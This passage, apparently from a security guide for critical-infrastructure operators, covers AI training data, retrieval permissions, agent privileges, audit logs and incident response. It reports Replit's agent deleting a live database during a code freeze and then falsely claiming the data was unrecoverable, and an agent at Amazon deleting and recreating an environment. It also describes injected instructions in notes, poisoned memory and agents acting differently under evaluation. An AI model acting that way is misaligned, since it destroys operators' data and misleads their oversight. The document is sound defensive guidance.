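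### Fine-tuning or retrieval

The utility can avoid much of this trouble by not fine-tuning its assistant. The assistant already searches the utility's documents for each answer, a method called retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. If a procedure is wrong, a document controller can correct it the same day. The assistant can also show the technician the page it used. Someone could still plant a false document in the index, but an investigator can find it, read it and delete it.

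Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change, since every revised procedure would need another round of training. Any sensitive plant data that persists in the weights is also hard to remove or restrict to certain users. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a consistent format or the company's abbreviations. It can also improve a small model enough for the utility to use it on its own servers.

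An operator should probably start with a good prompt and retrieval, measure where they fail, and fine-tune only if the failures matter and training fixes them. The example utility does not fine-tune its assistant, but it has to train its pump predictor on past readings. An operator that buys a ready-made predictor should ask the vendor for records of where the data came from and who trained the model.

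### The fine-tuning procedure

The example utility has three data engineers, which is enough to assign data preparation and training to different people. It follows this procedure whenever it retrains the predictor, and would do the same if it ever fine-tuned the assistant.

| Step | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the purpose | Reliability manager | A statement of what should improve, what must stay the same, and why a simpler change won't do |
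| Assemble the data | First data engineer | The data set and a record of every source in it |
| Approve the data | Maintenance supervisor | A signed result of the checks against repair records and of the sample review |
| Train the model | Second data engineer | A new model, made from the approved data with approved code |
| Compare the models | Reliability engineer | A list of differences from the original model and the last approved version |
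| Decide on release | Reliability manager | A written decision to release, retrain or reject |
| Release the model | Platform engineer | The approved version in service |

The reliability engineer who compares the models also gives the approval that the role table requires, so the reliability manager cannot release a version over the engineer's objection.

The source record lists where each batch of data came from, the dates it covers, who collected and labelled it, any removals or corrections, and the hash of the final file. It also names any AI model that generated examples. If the utility learns a year later that one contractor was dishonest, or that a vibration sensor was faulty throughout May, it can use the record to identify the affected data and every model trained on it, instead of having to distrust the whole data set.

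The platform builds an isolated environment for each training run and deletes it afterwards. It has no internet connection, and nobody can log in while the job is running. Its service account can read only the approved data, because training jobs otherwise often have far more access than they need. Reese and colleagues point to a similar design in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where frequent rebuilding removes changes that an insider makes to the environment. Rebuilding does not reverse the effect of training data on the weights, so data approval still matters.

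The comparison should examine individual pumps, because a higher average score can hide much worse predictions for some of them. The reliability engineer runs the old and new predictors on the past year's readings and examines every pump for which only one gives a warning. If the new version misses failures on one type of pump, the second data engineer trains another copy without the newest batch of data. If the missing warnings return, that batch is the likely cause.

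A fine-tuned assistant would need to be compared with the supplier's original model on questions about its work, requests it ought to refuse, and subjects unrelated to pumps. Some questions should use the same format as the training examples, because Betley and colleagues found that misbehaviour was stronger in that format. An auditing agent with access to the training data can add to these tests, but its approval should not replace anyone else's.

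If the comparison turns up something nobody can explain, the reliability manager rejects the model. Trying to train the fault away is risky because more training may only hide the fault. The utility instead removes the doubtful data and trains again from a trusted starting point, which for a language model is the supplier's original version. Starting from the last fine-tuned version would save time, but any backdoor in that version could carry over into the new one.

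A version that passes then goes through the same signing and gradual release as any high-ranked change. Retraining the predictor this way twice a year might take two or three weeks of staff time in total. An operator that cannot spare the time has another reason to buy a finished predictor.

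## Connecting models to production data and control systems

An approved model with clean training data can still do harm through the data and tools it is connected to. If it can read the company's documents, it may reveal them to people who are not authorized to see them. If it can use tools, a user may get it to do things their own account does not allow. Whoever connects the model therefore changes what all its users can see and do.

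Two sets of joint guidance address these dangers. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies published four principles for AI in OT: understand the technology, check that the plant has a good reason to use it, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes. In April 2026, the ACSC and five partner agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers agents built on language models. Both groups want operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established tool may already do the job, or they may be able to drop a tedious process instead of automating it.

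### How document search loses permissions

An assistant that answers questions about company documents usually relies on an index. To build one, software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, turns each passage into an embedding (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the passage's meaning), and stores the two together. When someone asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and puts them into the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages.

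A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, against a passage at (4, 3), and 0 against a passage at (4, −3). The score is the same regardless of who asks the question.

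Indexing programs often drop document permissions. A file server stores the list of people who may open a document separately from the document's text. The indexing program typically reads everything through one powerful service account and copies only the text. Unless an engineer has configured it to copy the access lists too, anyone who can use the assistant can get at every passage.

Suppose a power company's 900 employees share an assistant that searches 20,000 engineering documents. About 300 of these contain information that NERC protects, such as diagrams of the control-centre network, and only 25 employees are authorised to read them. Without access lists in the index, the other 875 can get that information by asking the assistant, and some will get it by accident. A technician who asks why a substation keeps losing its data link may receive an answer that includes the network addresses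 of protected devices.

A stolen index is dangerous even if the thief gets only the embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings (a token is a word or part of a word). Longer passages may be harder to recover, but the company should still protect embeddings as strictly as the documents.

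### Checking permission at each question

The company can attach each document's access list to every passage taken from it, then search only the passages that the person asking is allowed to read. A cruder design searches everything and then removes the forbidden passages from the results, which also protects the text but makes the answers worse. If someone is allowed to read a fifth of the passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of two of the top ten results will remain. For about 11% of questions, none will remain (0.8^10).

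Copied access lists also go out of date. If the index copies them at 2 a.m. each night and a manager removes an engineer's access at 9 a.m., the engineer can still search the documents for another 17 hours. With a weekly copy, the delay could approach seven days, far beyond CIP-004's deadline for people who leave. The assistant should therefore check with the document system, just before the passages enter the prompt, that the person may still open each source. It has to run this check under the person's identity, because its own service account can open everything and would always pass.

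An instruction in the system prompt to keep the diagrams secret is no substitute for access controls, because the protected text is already in the model's prompt and a cleverly worded question may draw it out. Saved answers need access controls too, because some systems reuse an earlier answer when a similar question comes in, which can show another user information that only the first user was allowed to see.

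Even a perfect check reproduces any mistakes in the original permissions. Someone may have saved a network diagram years ago in a folder open to all staff. Few people would have found it by browsing, but an assistant can find it in seconds. Before connecting a folder, the company should search it for protected material and correct the permissions. It can then use a test account with no authorisation to ask 50 questions whose answers appear only in protected documents, and should investigate any correct answer.

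A separate assistant for the 25 engineers authorised to see the diagrams is safer than a filter in the shared assistant, because a fault in the filter would expose the diagrams to everyone. The risk also depends on where the model runs. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models in public clouds or other environments that outsiders control.

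The US energy regulator's staff report on its 2026 audits discusses AI tools' access under CIP-004, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The consultancy's follow-up, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, raises the question of which updates to an AI tool should reopen an access approval. A reasonable rule would cover any update that changes what the tool can read, who can query it or where it sends text. Under that rule, a new connector to the drawings archive would require a new approval, but an update that only improved the wording of the tool's answers would not.

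### Conversation logs and saved memory

The log of a conversation may contain the question, the retrieved passages and the reply, so an assistant that enforces every document permission can still copy protected diagrams into its logs. If six people at the power company can read the logs and only two of them are authorised to see the diagrams, the other four have gained access that nobody approved.

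The company should classify a log at the level of the most sensitive document the assistant can retrieve. It can make the log less sensitive by recording each passage's identifier and hash instead of its text. An investigator with the right permission can look up the passage if the company keeps old versions of its documents. The logged questions remain sensitive, because an attacker can learn where the grid is weak from a month of queries about one failing transformer.

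Saved memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. If an assistant saves that a certain relay has no backup, it may repeat this to the engineer who mentioned it after they have moved to another job, or to a colleague if users share a memory. A note planted by an attacker, such as "the isolation step is optional on pump 12", can also persist in memory. Each user should therefore have a separate memory that they can read and delete. Entries should expire, perhaps after 90 days, and the company should clear a user's saved memory when they change roles.

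The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents are attractive targets because they bring together users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services. Keys should never enter a prompt, a log or an agent's memory. The software that calls a tool can add the key after the model has produced its request, so the key never passes through the model.

### Data that staff paste into unapproved tools

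Controls on a company's own assistant do not protect data that staff paste into a public chatbot. Official statistics on how often this happens in infrastructure companies are scarce. The figure in Australia's risk review, about half of those surveyed, comes from an academic study of all kinds of work, and it counts people, not incidents. Security vendors publish many other estimates, but they sell products that detect the behaviour and often measure only their own customers.

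In October 2025 the government of New South Wales disclosed that a former contractor to its Reconstruction Authority, which helps communities rebuild after disasters, had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT that March without permission. The file had more than 12,000 rows and included personal details of up to 3,000 applicants to a programme for flood-affected homes. The government said it had no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data. A contractor at a water utility could upload a spreadsheet of pump locations, alarm settings and maintenance dates just as quickly.

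CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend inspecting prompts and outputs with data loss prevention software, which checks for sensitive content leaving the network. They also advise operators to track outgoing data by device and by user. Data loss prevention software recognises a marked document or a list of device addresses fairly well, but it may miss a technician's own description of the same network. It also cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a personal phone.

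Most people who paste company data into unapproved AI tools are trying to finish a task, so an approved tool that does the task well probably prevents more leaks than a ban. The company also needs people to report their mistakes quickly. If an engineer reports within the hour that they pasted in a script containing a password, IT can change the password before anyone uses it.

### When an agent has more authority than its user

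A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an insider who exploits one. In their example, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent carries out both requests because its permissions allow them.

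The logs can make such an attack harder to spot. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

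To prevent this, the system that carries out an action should proceed only if both the agent and the person asking have permission. At the example water utility, the work-order agent can reschedule a job but a stores clerk cannot. If the clerk asks the agent to postpone the repair of an intake pump, the work-order system should refuse. It should check permissions on every request, because a permission granted when the agent started may no longer be valid an hour later. When an agent runs on a schedule, there is no person whose permissions can be checked, so the agent's own permissions have to be narrow enough to be safe without that check.

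The permission check should run outside the model. An agent that reads technicians' notes may come across a sentence such as "cancel all other work on this pump", and language models cannot reliably distinguish text they should follow from text they should only read. Filters catch some of the attacks that exploit this weakness. A separate permission check still works when a filter fails, provided the model cannot change the check.

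### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin posted on X that he had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then generated a message that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried the recovery function and it worked.

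Replit did not dispute this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent but the agent could not change anything.

Lemkin ordered the freeze in a conversation with the agent, which still had permission to delete the database. Removing that permission would have enforced the freeze whatever the model produced. The false message about recovery matters as much for an operator, because staff under pressure may act on an agent's account of the damage it caused. Staff should check the system directly.

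### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of the cloud's 39 regions. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. According to The Decoder, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays an Amazon employee's account that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

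Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event was extremely limited and that no customers had enquired about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

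These accounts conflict less than the argument suggests, because Amazon explained why the deletion was possible and the employees described how it happened. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but noted that an agent made this one. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* gives the most useful detail for infrastructure operators, which is that Kiro's changes normally needed two people's approval, but the agent had its human operator's permissions, and these were wider than intended. An agent that inherits excessive rights can use them within seconds, whereas an engineer may never use them or may hesitate before deleting a live system.

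Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. An operator adopting the same rule should specify both in writing.

### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools to help reach the money. The table is based on Binance's initial report, as covered in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

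| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team tries to install an AI coding tool and downloads tampered software. Binance replaces the computer and changes the engineer's credentials, but the attackers have learned who works on the wallets. |
| September | A second engineer, who is looking for a new job, goes through interviews with a fictitious company and downloads a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer. |
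| 20 October | From that computer, the attackers use an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. On one they find permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on the company's servers. |
| 29 October | Using stolen credentials, they deploy a container and run a script that starts the theft. |

The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea rejected the claim. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline is in Australian dollars) points out that Binance has not said what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it to gain control of the computers. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the phrase it quotes from Binance, "compromised internal AI tooling", could also mean that the tool worked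 as designed for someone using a stolen account.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The rest was familiar: a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal seems right, so ordinary controls could have stopped the attack at several points. But a tool that can reach several engineers' computers is a privileged system. An operator should list everything its internal AI tools can control and ask what a thief could do with them from one employee's laptop.

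Segal also points out that an employee who caught malware in a job interview has a reason to hide it, because reporting it means admitting they were looking for another job. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish such reports. Binance says it has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, but it is keeping some of its new measures private, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

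### Limiting what an agent can do

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what operators want from agents. But in the same guidance, they also say that agents already support mission-critical work, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions. Operators can perhaps best treat the restriction as a starting point and expand an agent's access only after a period of good results.

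Each agent needs its own identity and cryptographic keys. An agent that uses an engineer's login gets all of that engineer's rights, as apparently happened with Kiro. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not in it. During its monthly search for unlisted pilots, the operator can compare the register with the agents actually running.

An agent should start with permission to read only what it needs, and its credentials should expire quickly. For privileged actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials like those the example utility gives its engineers. Someone who finds a key in an old notebook may still be able to use it if it lasts a year, but a 15-minute key will almost certainly have expired. Short-lived credentials help less if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will keep obtaining new ones.

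The example utility sets these limits for its work-order agent.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read pump warnings and repair histories | Allowed |
| Open a work order | Allowed, up to 20 a day |
| Move a job by up to a week | Allowed, and a planner can reverse it |
| Cancel a job or order parts costing over $5,000 | A planner approves each one |
| Close a work order, delete a record or change its own permissions | Blocked |
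| Send a command to plant equipment | Blocked |

The daily cap limits the damage from unforeseen errors. If the predictor malfunctions and reports that every pump is failing, the agent stops at 20 orders and a planner investigates. The agent normally opens three or four a day, so the cap rarely interferes with its work. If an agent needs to remove records, the system can hide them for 30 days before deleting them. Backups should be kept under an account the agent cannot access.

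The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The approver also has to see the exact action, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews them, which would have stopped the "clean up the firewall logs" request.

For actions of moderate risk, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This seems weaker than it sounds, because agents that use the same model and read the same poisoned document may all make the same mistake. A fixed rule, such as refusing to postpone any job on a pump with an active alarm, may be more dependable than a second agent's approval.

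### Moving data out of the plant

The pump predictor needs vibration readings from the plant, but it does not need access to the plant's systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the OT network push data to the AI system, so that it never has standing access to the plant. Where data must reach the business network, they advise one-way transfer and a staging area that the operator audits.

At the example utility, a program inside the plant network collects vibration, temperature and flow readings every five minutes and sends them to a staging server between the plant and business networks. The server checks that each file contains only the expected columns and plausible numbers, and the predictor reads the files from there. A firewall can enforce this one-way flow in software, but an administrator can change its rules. A data diode enforces it physically, typically with a light source at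 one end of a fibre and only a detector at the other.

Many network protocols require a reply to every message, which the diode blocks, so the utility needs special software on each side. The predictor also cannot request a lost file again, so the sending program has to repeat recent data as a precaution. A model that runs inside the plant, for example on a local controller, cannot receive updates through the diode, so someone has to bring in the signed file by a separate, supervised route.

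One-way transfer also does not prevent harm from bad advice, because staff can act on it themselves. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, an executive at the AI security company Noma Security, gives the example of a language model at a water treatment plant that misreads odd sensor data and makes a recommendation that leads to the wrong dose of chemicals. The water may be unsafe even though no attacker has broken in. To catch such errors, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. In their example of a maintenance model with read-only access, a separate statistical check also looks for unusual predictions.

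Some operators want a model to adjust equipment directly, and about a quarter of the operational deployments in the SANS survey could already write to control systems. The agencies advise limiting this unless a person is in the loop. If the example utility let the predictor slow a pump, the safest design would put a broker, a small program with fixed rules, between the predictor and the pump. The broker might accept only one kind of message, a speed between 70% and 100%, and refuse any change of more than five percentage points in ten minutes. The predictor then couldn't stop the pump, even if it was wrong or an attacker controlled it. The people who maintain the predictor should not have permission to change the broker's rules, and the pump's own protection system should work without the predictor or the broker.

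In North America, giving a model access to grid control systems also brings legal duties on access control, change management and vulnerability assessment. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that these duties may be hard to meet when a model changes often. It found that no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, so companies must work out much of this themselves.

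The plant should also be able to operate if any connection is lost. In May 2026 CISA told infrastructure operators to prepare to run for weeks or months while cut off from business networks, suppliers and the internet, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*. During such a disconnection, the example utility's predictor would receive no data, and the maintenance team would have to return to manual checks immediately. It can do so only if it has kept the instruments and some people who know how to use them. A yearly exercise with the link switched off would show whether the team can still do these checks.

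### Are agents insiders or software?

Several of the security executives in SecureWorld's article argue that agents should count as insiders. Like employees, agents hold legitimate access, and a well-written message can mislead them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat while it appears to work normally. They add that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which would make passing a test weaker evidence than it is for ordinary software.

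The same agencies also give an argument against treating AI agents as insiders. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want operators to secure them within existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Insider programmes are designed for people, but an engineer can run an agent through the same task 1,000 times, compare it with last month's version or restore an earlier copy, none of which is possible with an employee. Comparing agents with staff also hides the risk that 100 copies of an agent will share the same faults, which is mostly not true of 100 employees.

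The disagreement is partly about how well testing predicts an agent's behaviour. Tests are not yet reliable enough for an operator to approve an agent much as it approves a new version of the pump predictor, and the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It therefore makes sense to restrict and review an agent's access as strictly as a contractor's, while testing and versioning the agent as software.

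Responsibility should stay with people under either approach. Australian law is consistent with this, since an agent does not fit its definition of a critical worker. At the example utility, the planning manager is responsible for the work-order agent. If the agent does something harmful, the security team suspends it and treats the event first as a software fault or an intrusion. The team also finds out whose request, document or configuration change led to the action, and brings in the insider-risk group if that person works for the utility. Investigating only the agent would have missed the employee who asked for the firewall logs to disappear.

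## Recording, detecting and responding to misuse

An investigator can trace a harmful change to a person only if the systems kept good records before anyone suspected a problem. The example utility therefore records every privileged act, including attempts the platform refuses. This is its record of one change to the maintenance assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | The platform engineer's named account, security key and computer |
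| When | 3 November, 14:02 to 14:09 |
| Under which approval | Request 212, which the safety engineer approved at 11:30 |
| What changed | One sentence in the system prompt, with the old and new text |
| From and to | Assistant 41 to Assistant 42, with the hash of each |
| On what data | The document collections the assistant may read (for a training run, the hash of the training set) |
| On whose behalf | Nobody else (for an agent, the person who made the request) |
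| Result | Released to one depot |

The approval field is the most useful for detection because software can check it against the approval system and find any change that nobody approved.

An agent's record needs more detail. If the work-order agent postpones a repair, the record should include the agent's service account and version, the planner who made the request, the exact command and the documents the agent had just read. Without the documents, an investigator couldn't tell whether the planner wanted the delay or a sentence planted in a technician's note caused it. When an agent runs on a schedule, the record should also include the schedule's owner. These details should come from the system that carried out the command, since an agent's own report of what it did may be false, as it was at Replit.

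From 10 June 2028, Australia's enhanced rules will require something similar for logins. According to Mellis and Masila, operators that must add phishing-resistant login under section 8B will have to log successful and failed attempts centrally, monitor them and review them routinely.

### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

An administrator who controls the log of their own work can make a bad change and erase the evidence. Three minutes after deleting the first database at Opexus, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Clearing a server's logs achieves little if the server has already sent a copy somewhere the administrator cannot reach.

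The example utility's systems send each record within seconds to an archive run by an outside security provider. The two security analysts manage the utility's own log settings, so they are allowed to search the archive but not change it. The archive uses write-once storage, which prevents records from being altered or deleted before a set date.

The archive also links the records in a hash chain to reveal tampering. It calculates each hash from the record and the previous hash: h₅₀₀ = H(record 500, h₄₉₉), where H is the hash function. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An intruder could recalculate all of them, so the archive sends its latest hash to a neighbouring utility every hour. The intruder would then have to alter the neighbour's copy too. The newest records are the least protected, because someone could delete those added since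 the last hash was sent.

A hash chain preserves a false record as faithfully as a true one. It also can't help if the software never wrote the record.

### Actions that never reached the log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had read the file. Korman could make this happen by asking Copilot not to provide a link to the file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. An employee about to join a competitor could have gone through confidential files this way. The flaw did not give users access to more files, because Copilot reads only what the signed-in user may read.

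According to Korman, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It declined to list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because the fix would reach customers automatically, and said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that when the test was repeated after the fix, the log listed the files correctly.

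Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that customers would otherwise have to patch. But many organisations use audit logs as evidence, and the fix did not fill in the missing entries. If a log shows no Copilot entry for a file before 18 August 2025, that is not good evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it.

Missing records of changes are especially dangerous because one change can affect everyone who uses the system. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log four kinds of change in August and September 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation log, published the new version and questioned it anonymously from outside, all without leaving the expected records.

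Microsoft fixed all four by early October. In November, Datadog found that the log was again missing some changes to login requirements and conversation logging. The problem was still there in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce it. Datadog sells log monitoring, but operators can easily repeat its test by making each kind of change to a dummy agent, waiting 24 hours and searching the log.

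Many organisations know little about what their AI agents do, but the US defence agency's figure of 44%, reported by FedScoop, is uncertain. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), which announces a Ponemon Institute survey, says "nearly half" had minimal or no visibility of their agents' activity. It gives 44% as the share who said malicious use of agents would increase the risk of data theft. The agency may have used this survey and confused the two figures, or 44% may be correct for both. All 354 organisations surveyed had suffered a material insider incident, and DTEX sells monitoring software, so the result may not apply to infrastructure operators in general.

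### How long to keep prompts

CISC advises operators to log the text of conversations, but this is the most revealing part of the record and therefore the riskiest to keep. Microsoft leaves it out of its general audit log for this reason, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise read them all. Operators can do the same by keeping a general log of who did what and a separate conversation log that very few people can open.

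The example utility deletes conversations after 90 days. Organisations in the Ponemon survey took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, so a 30-day limit would often destroy evidence that investigators still needed. Even 90 days will be too short for incidents that take far longer than average. The utility keeps records of changes and training data for three years after it retires the model, because a poisoned data set can cause harm long after someone assembled it. These records also contain much less personal information than conversations do. Operators subject to the EU's minimum for automatic logs must keep those logs for at least six months.

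Keeping conversations also creates legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, notes that if a record shows Copilot consulted certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files. Once the utility expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it has to stop deleting anything relevant.

The burden on staff is harder to measure. A technician may mention an illness or a dispute with a manager in a prompt. If staff believe that managers read their conversations, some will switch to a personal chatbot that the utility cannot monitor. The utility therefore tells staff what it records. An analyst can open a conversation only for a named investigation and with the privacy officer's approval, and the archive records each access.

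### Fixed rules and learned baselines

A rule-based alert fires when an event meets a fixed condition, such as a live prompt whose hash is missing from the registry. Behavioural analytics software instead estimates each person's normal activity and scores departures from it. If an engineer copies an average of four model files a week, with a standard deviation of two, then a week with 30 copies is 13 standard deviations above the average, and the software would flag it. Most products combine many such measures and also compare people with colleagues in similar jobs.

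Baselines of normal activity can catch misuse that rules miss because no one anticipated it. They work best against stolen accounts, because a thief rarely behaves like the account's owner. They are weaker against a trusted engineer, who could add a harmful sentence to a prompt during an approved two-hour session and look normal on every measure, since editing prompts is their job. A patient thief can also copy slightly more each week until the software treats the new level as normal. Agents may be easier to monitor this way than people, because their work is more repetitive.

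Vendors rarely publish error rates. In the Ponemon survey, 42% of organisations used AI to detect or prevent insider risks, and nearly half cited fewer false positives as the main benefit, but DTEX does not say how many false positives remained. Academic studies do publish error rates, mostly for simulated companies. *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) reports detecting up to 85% of malicious insiders with a false-positive rate of 0.78%. The test data came from CERT's simulated organisations, in which the insiders follow scripted scenarios. Real saboteurs are probably harder to detect, though newer systems may do better.

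### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring has the same problem as vetting. Misuse is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 sessions are malicious and the detector catches 90% of them, which gives nine true alerts. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates, assuming an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is true | Analyst's time |
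|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 36 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% | 6 hours |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be an excellent result, 11 out of 12 alerts are false. Improving the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert, so an operator comparing products should ask about the false-alarm rate first.

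The workload also depends on how many sessions the detector monitors. If the example utility's 600 employees each log in once a day for 220 working days a year, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms a year, or six per working day, and analysts would soon stop reading them carefully. If it monitored only the 300 privileged grants, it would raise about three false alarms a year. Each alert would still very probably be false, but analysts could investigate them all properly.

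Requiring two warning signs before raising an alert can also help. If a second, independent detector had the same 90% and 1% rates, about eight of the ten malicious sessions would set off both detectors, along with only about ten innocent ones. In practice the signs are rarely independent. An engineer called in for an urgent repair, for example, may log in at an unusual hour and open unfamiliar files.

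### Events that deserve an alert every time

The example utility puts its behavioural scores in a weekly list for the analysts to review. It reserves immediate alerts for a handful of rare events with few innocent explanations.

| Event | Innocent explanation to check first |
|---|---|
| A live prompt, threshold or model file differs from the approved version | A release failed halfway |
| Logging stops, or someone deletes logs or changes what they record | A network fault |
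| Someone uses an emergency account | A real emergency or the quarterly test |
| Someone changes the approval rules or creates an administrator without approval | The engineer entered the wrong request number |
| A former employee's account or a revoked key tries to connect | A forgotten scheduled job |
| Someone exports weights, training data or logs in bulk without approval | A new backup job |
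| An agent gains a tool or write access without approval | A vendor's update |

Software can detect all of these by checking a fact against a list, without estimating what is normal for each person. If alerts arrive more than about once a week, the process that produces them is faulty, and the utility should fix it before people learn to ignore the alerts. Every alert goes to at least two people, because the person on duty may have caused it.

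### The first hours of a response

Suppose an alert at 9:10 shows that the live pump predictor's alarm threshold is higher than the approved one. The log shows that a platform engineer's account raised it at 2 a.m. without approval. The utility does not yet know whether the engineer made the change, someone used stolen credentials or a release went wrong, but the first steps are the same in each case.

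The security manager suspends the account, ends its open sessions, revokes its keys and stops every agent and scheduled job the engineer controls. An agent left running could repeat the change or delete evidence. The manager then calls the engineer on a number from the staff directory and explains that the suspension is a precaution. If the log doesn't point to one account, the manager suspends everyone's right to change the predictor. If the predictor could send commands to equipment, the control room would disconnect it first.

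Next, an analyst preserves the evidence by copying the live configuration, model file, recent readings and relevant logs to the protected archive and recording the hash of each copy. Restarting the server first could erase data held only in its working memory. For a hosted model, the analyst also asks the supplier to keep its logs, which it might otherwise delete on a schedule.

Meanwhile, the maintenance team goes back to manual checks on the 40 pumps that depend on the predictor, starting with those whose failure would cut off the most customers. The instructions should be on paper, because staff may be unable to reach the network.

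The platform engineer who is not under suspicion then restores the last configuration known to be good, which may be older than the last approved one. If someone also tampered with training data in March, every version trained since then is suspect.

The restored version has to pass the usual tests and give the right answer in the situation that exposed the problem. The reliability engineer also runs it on all the readings since 2 a.m. If it flags a pump that the altered version missed, someone should inspect that pump the same day. The manual checks continue until the team is satisfied with the predictor's results.

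### Running for three months in isolation

Restoring one predictor may take only hours, but if an intruder has spread through the business network, the utility may need to keep the plant disconnected from it for much longer. Section 8C of Australia's enhanced rules, which applies from 10 June 2028, covers this situation. Wong and colleagues read it as requiring critical systems to stay operational for at least three months while other systems are restored, and Mellis and Masila read it the same way.

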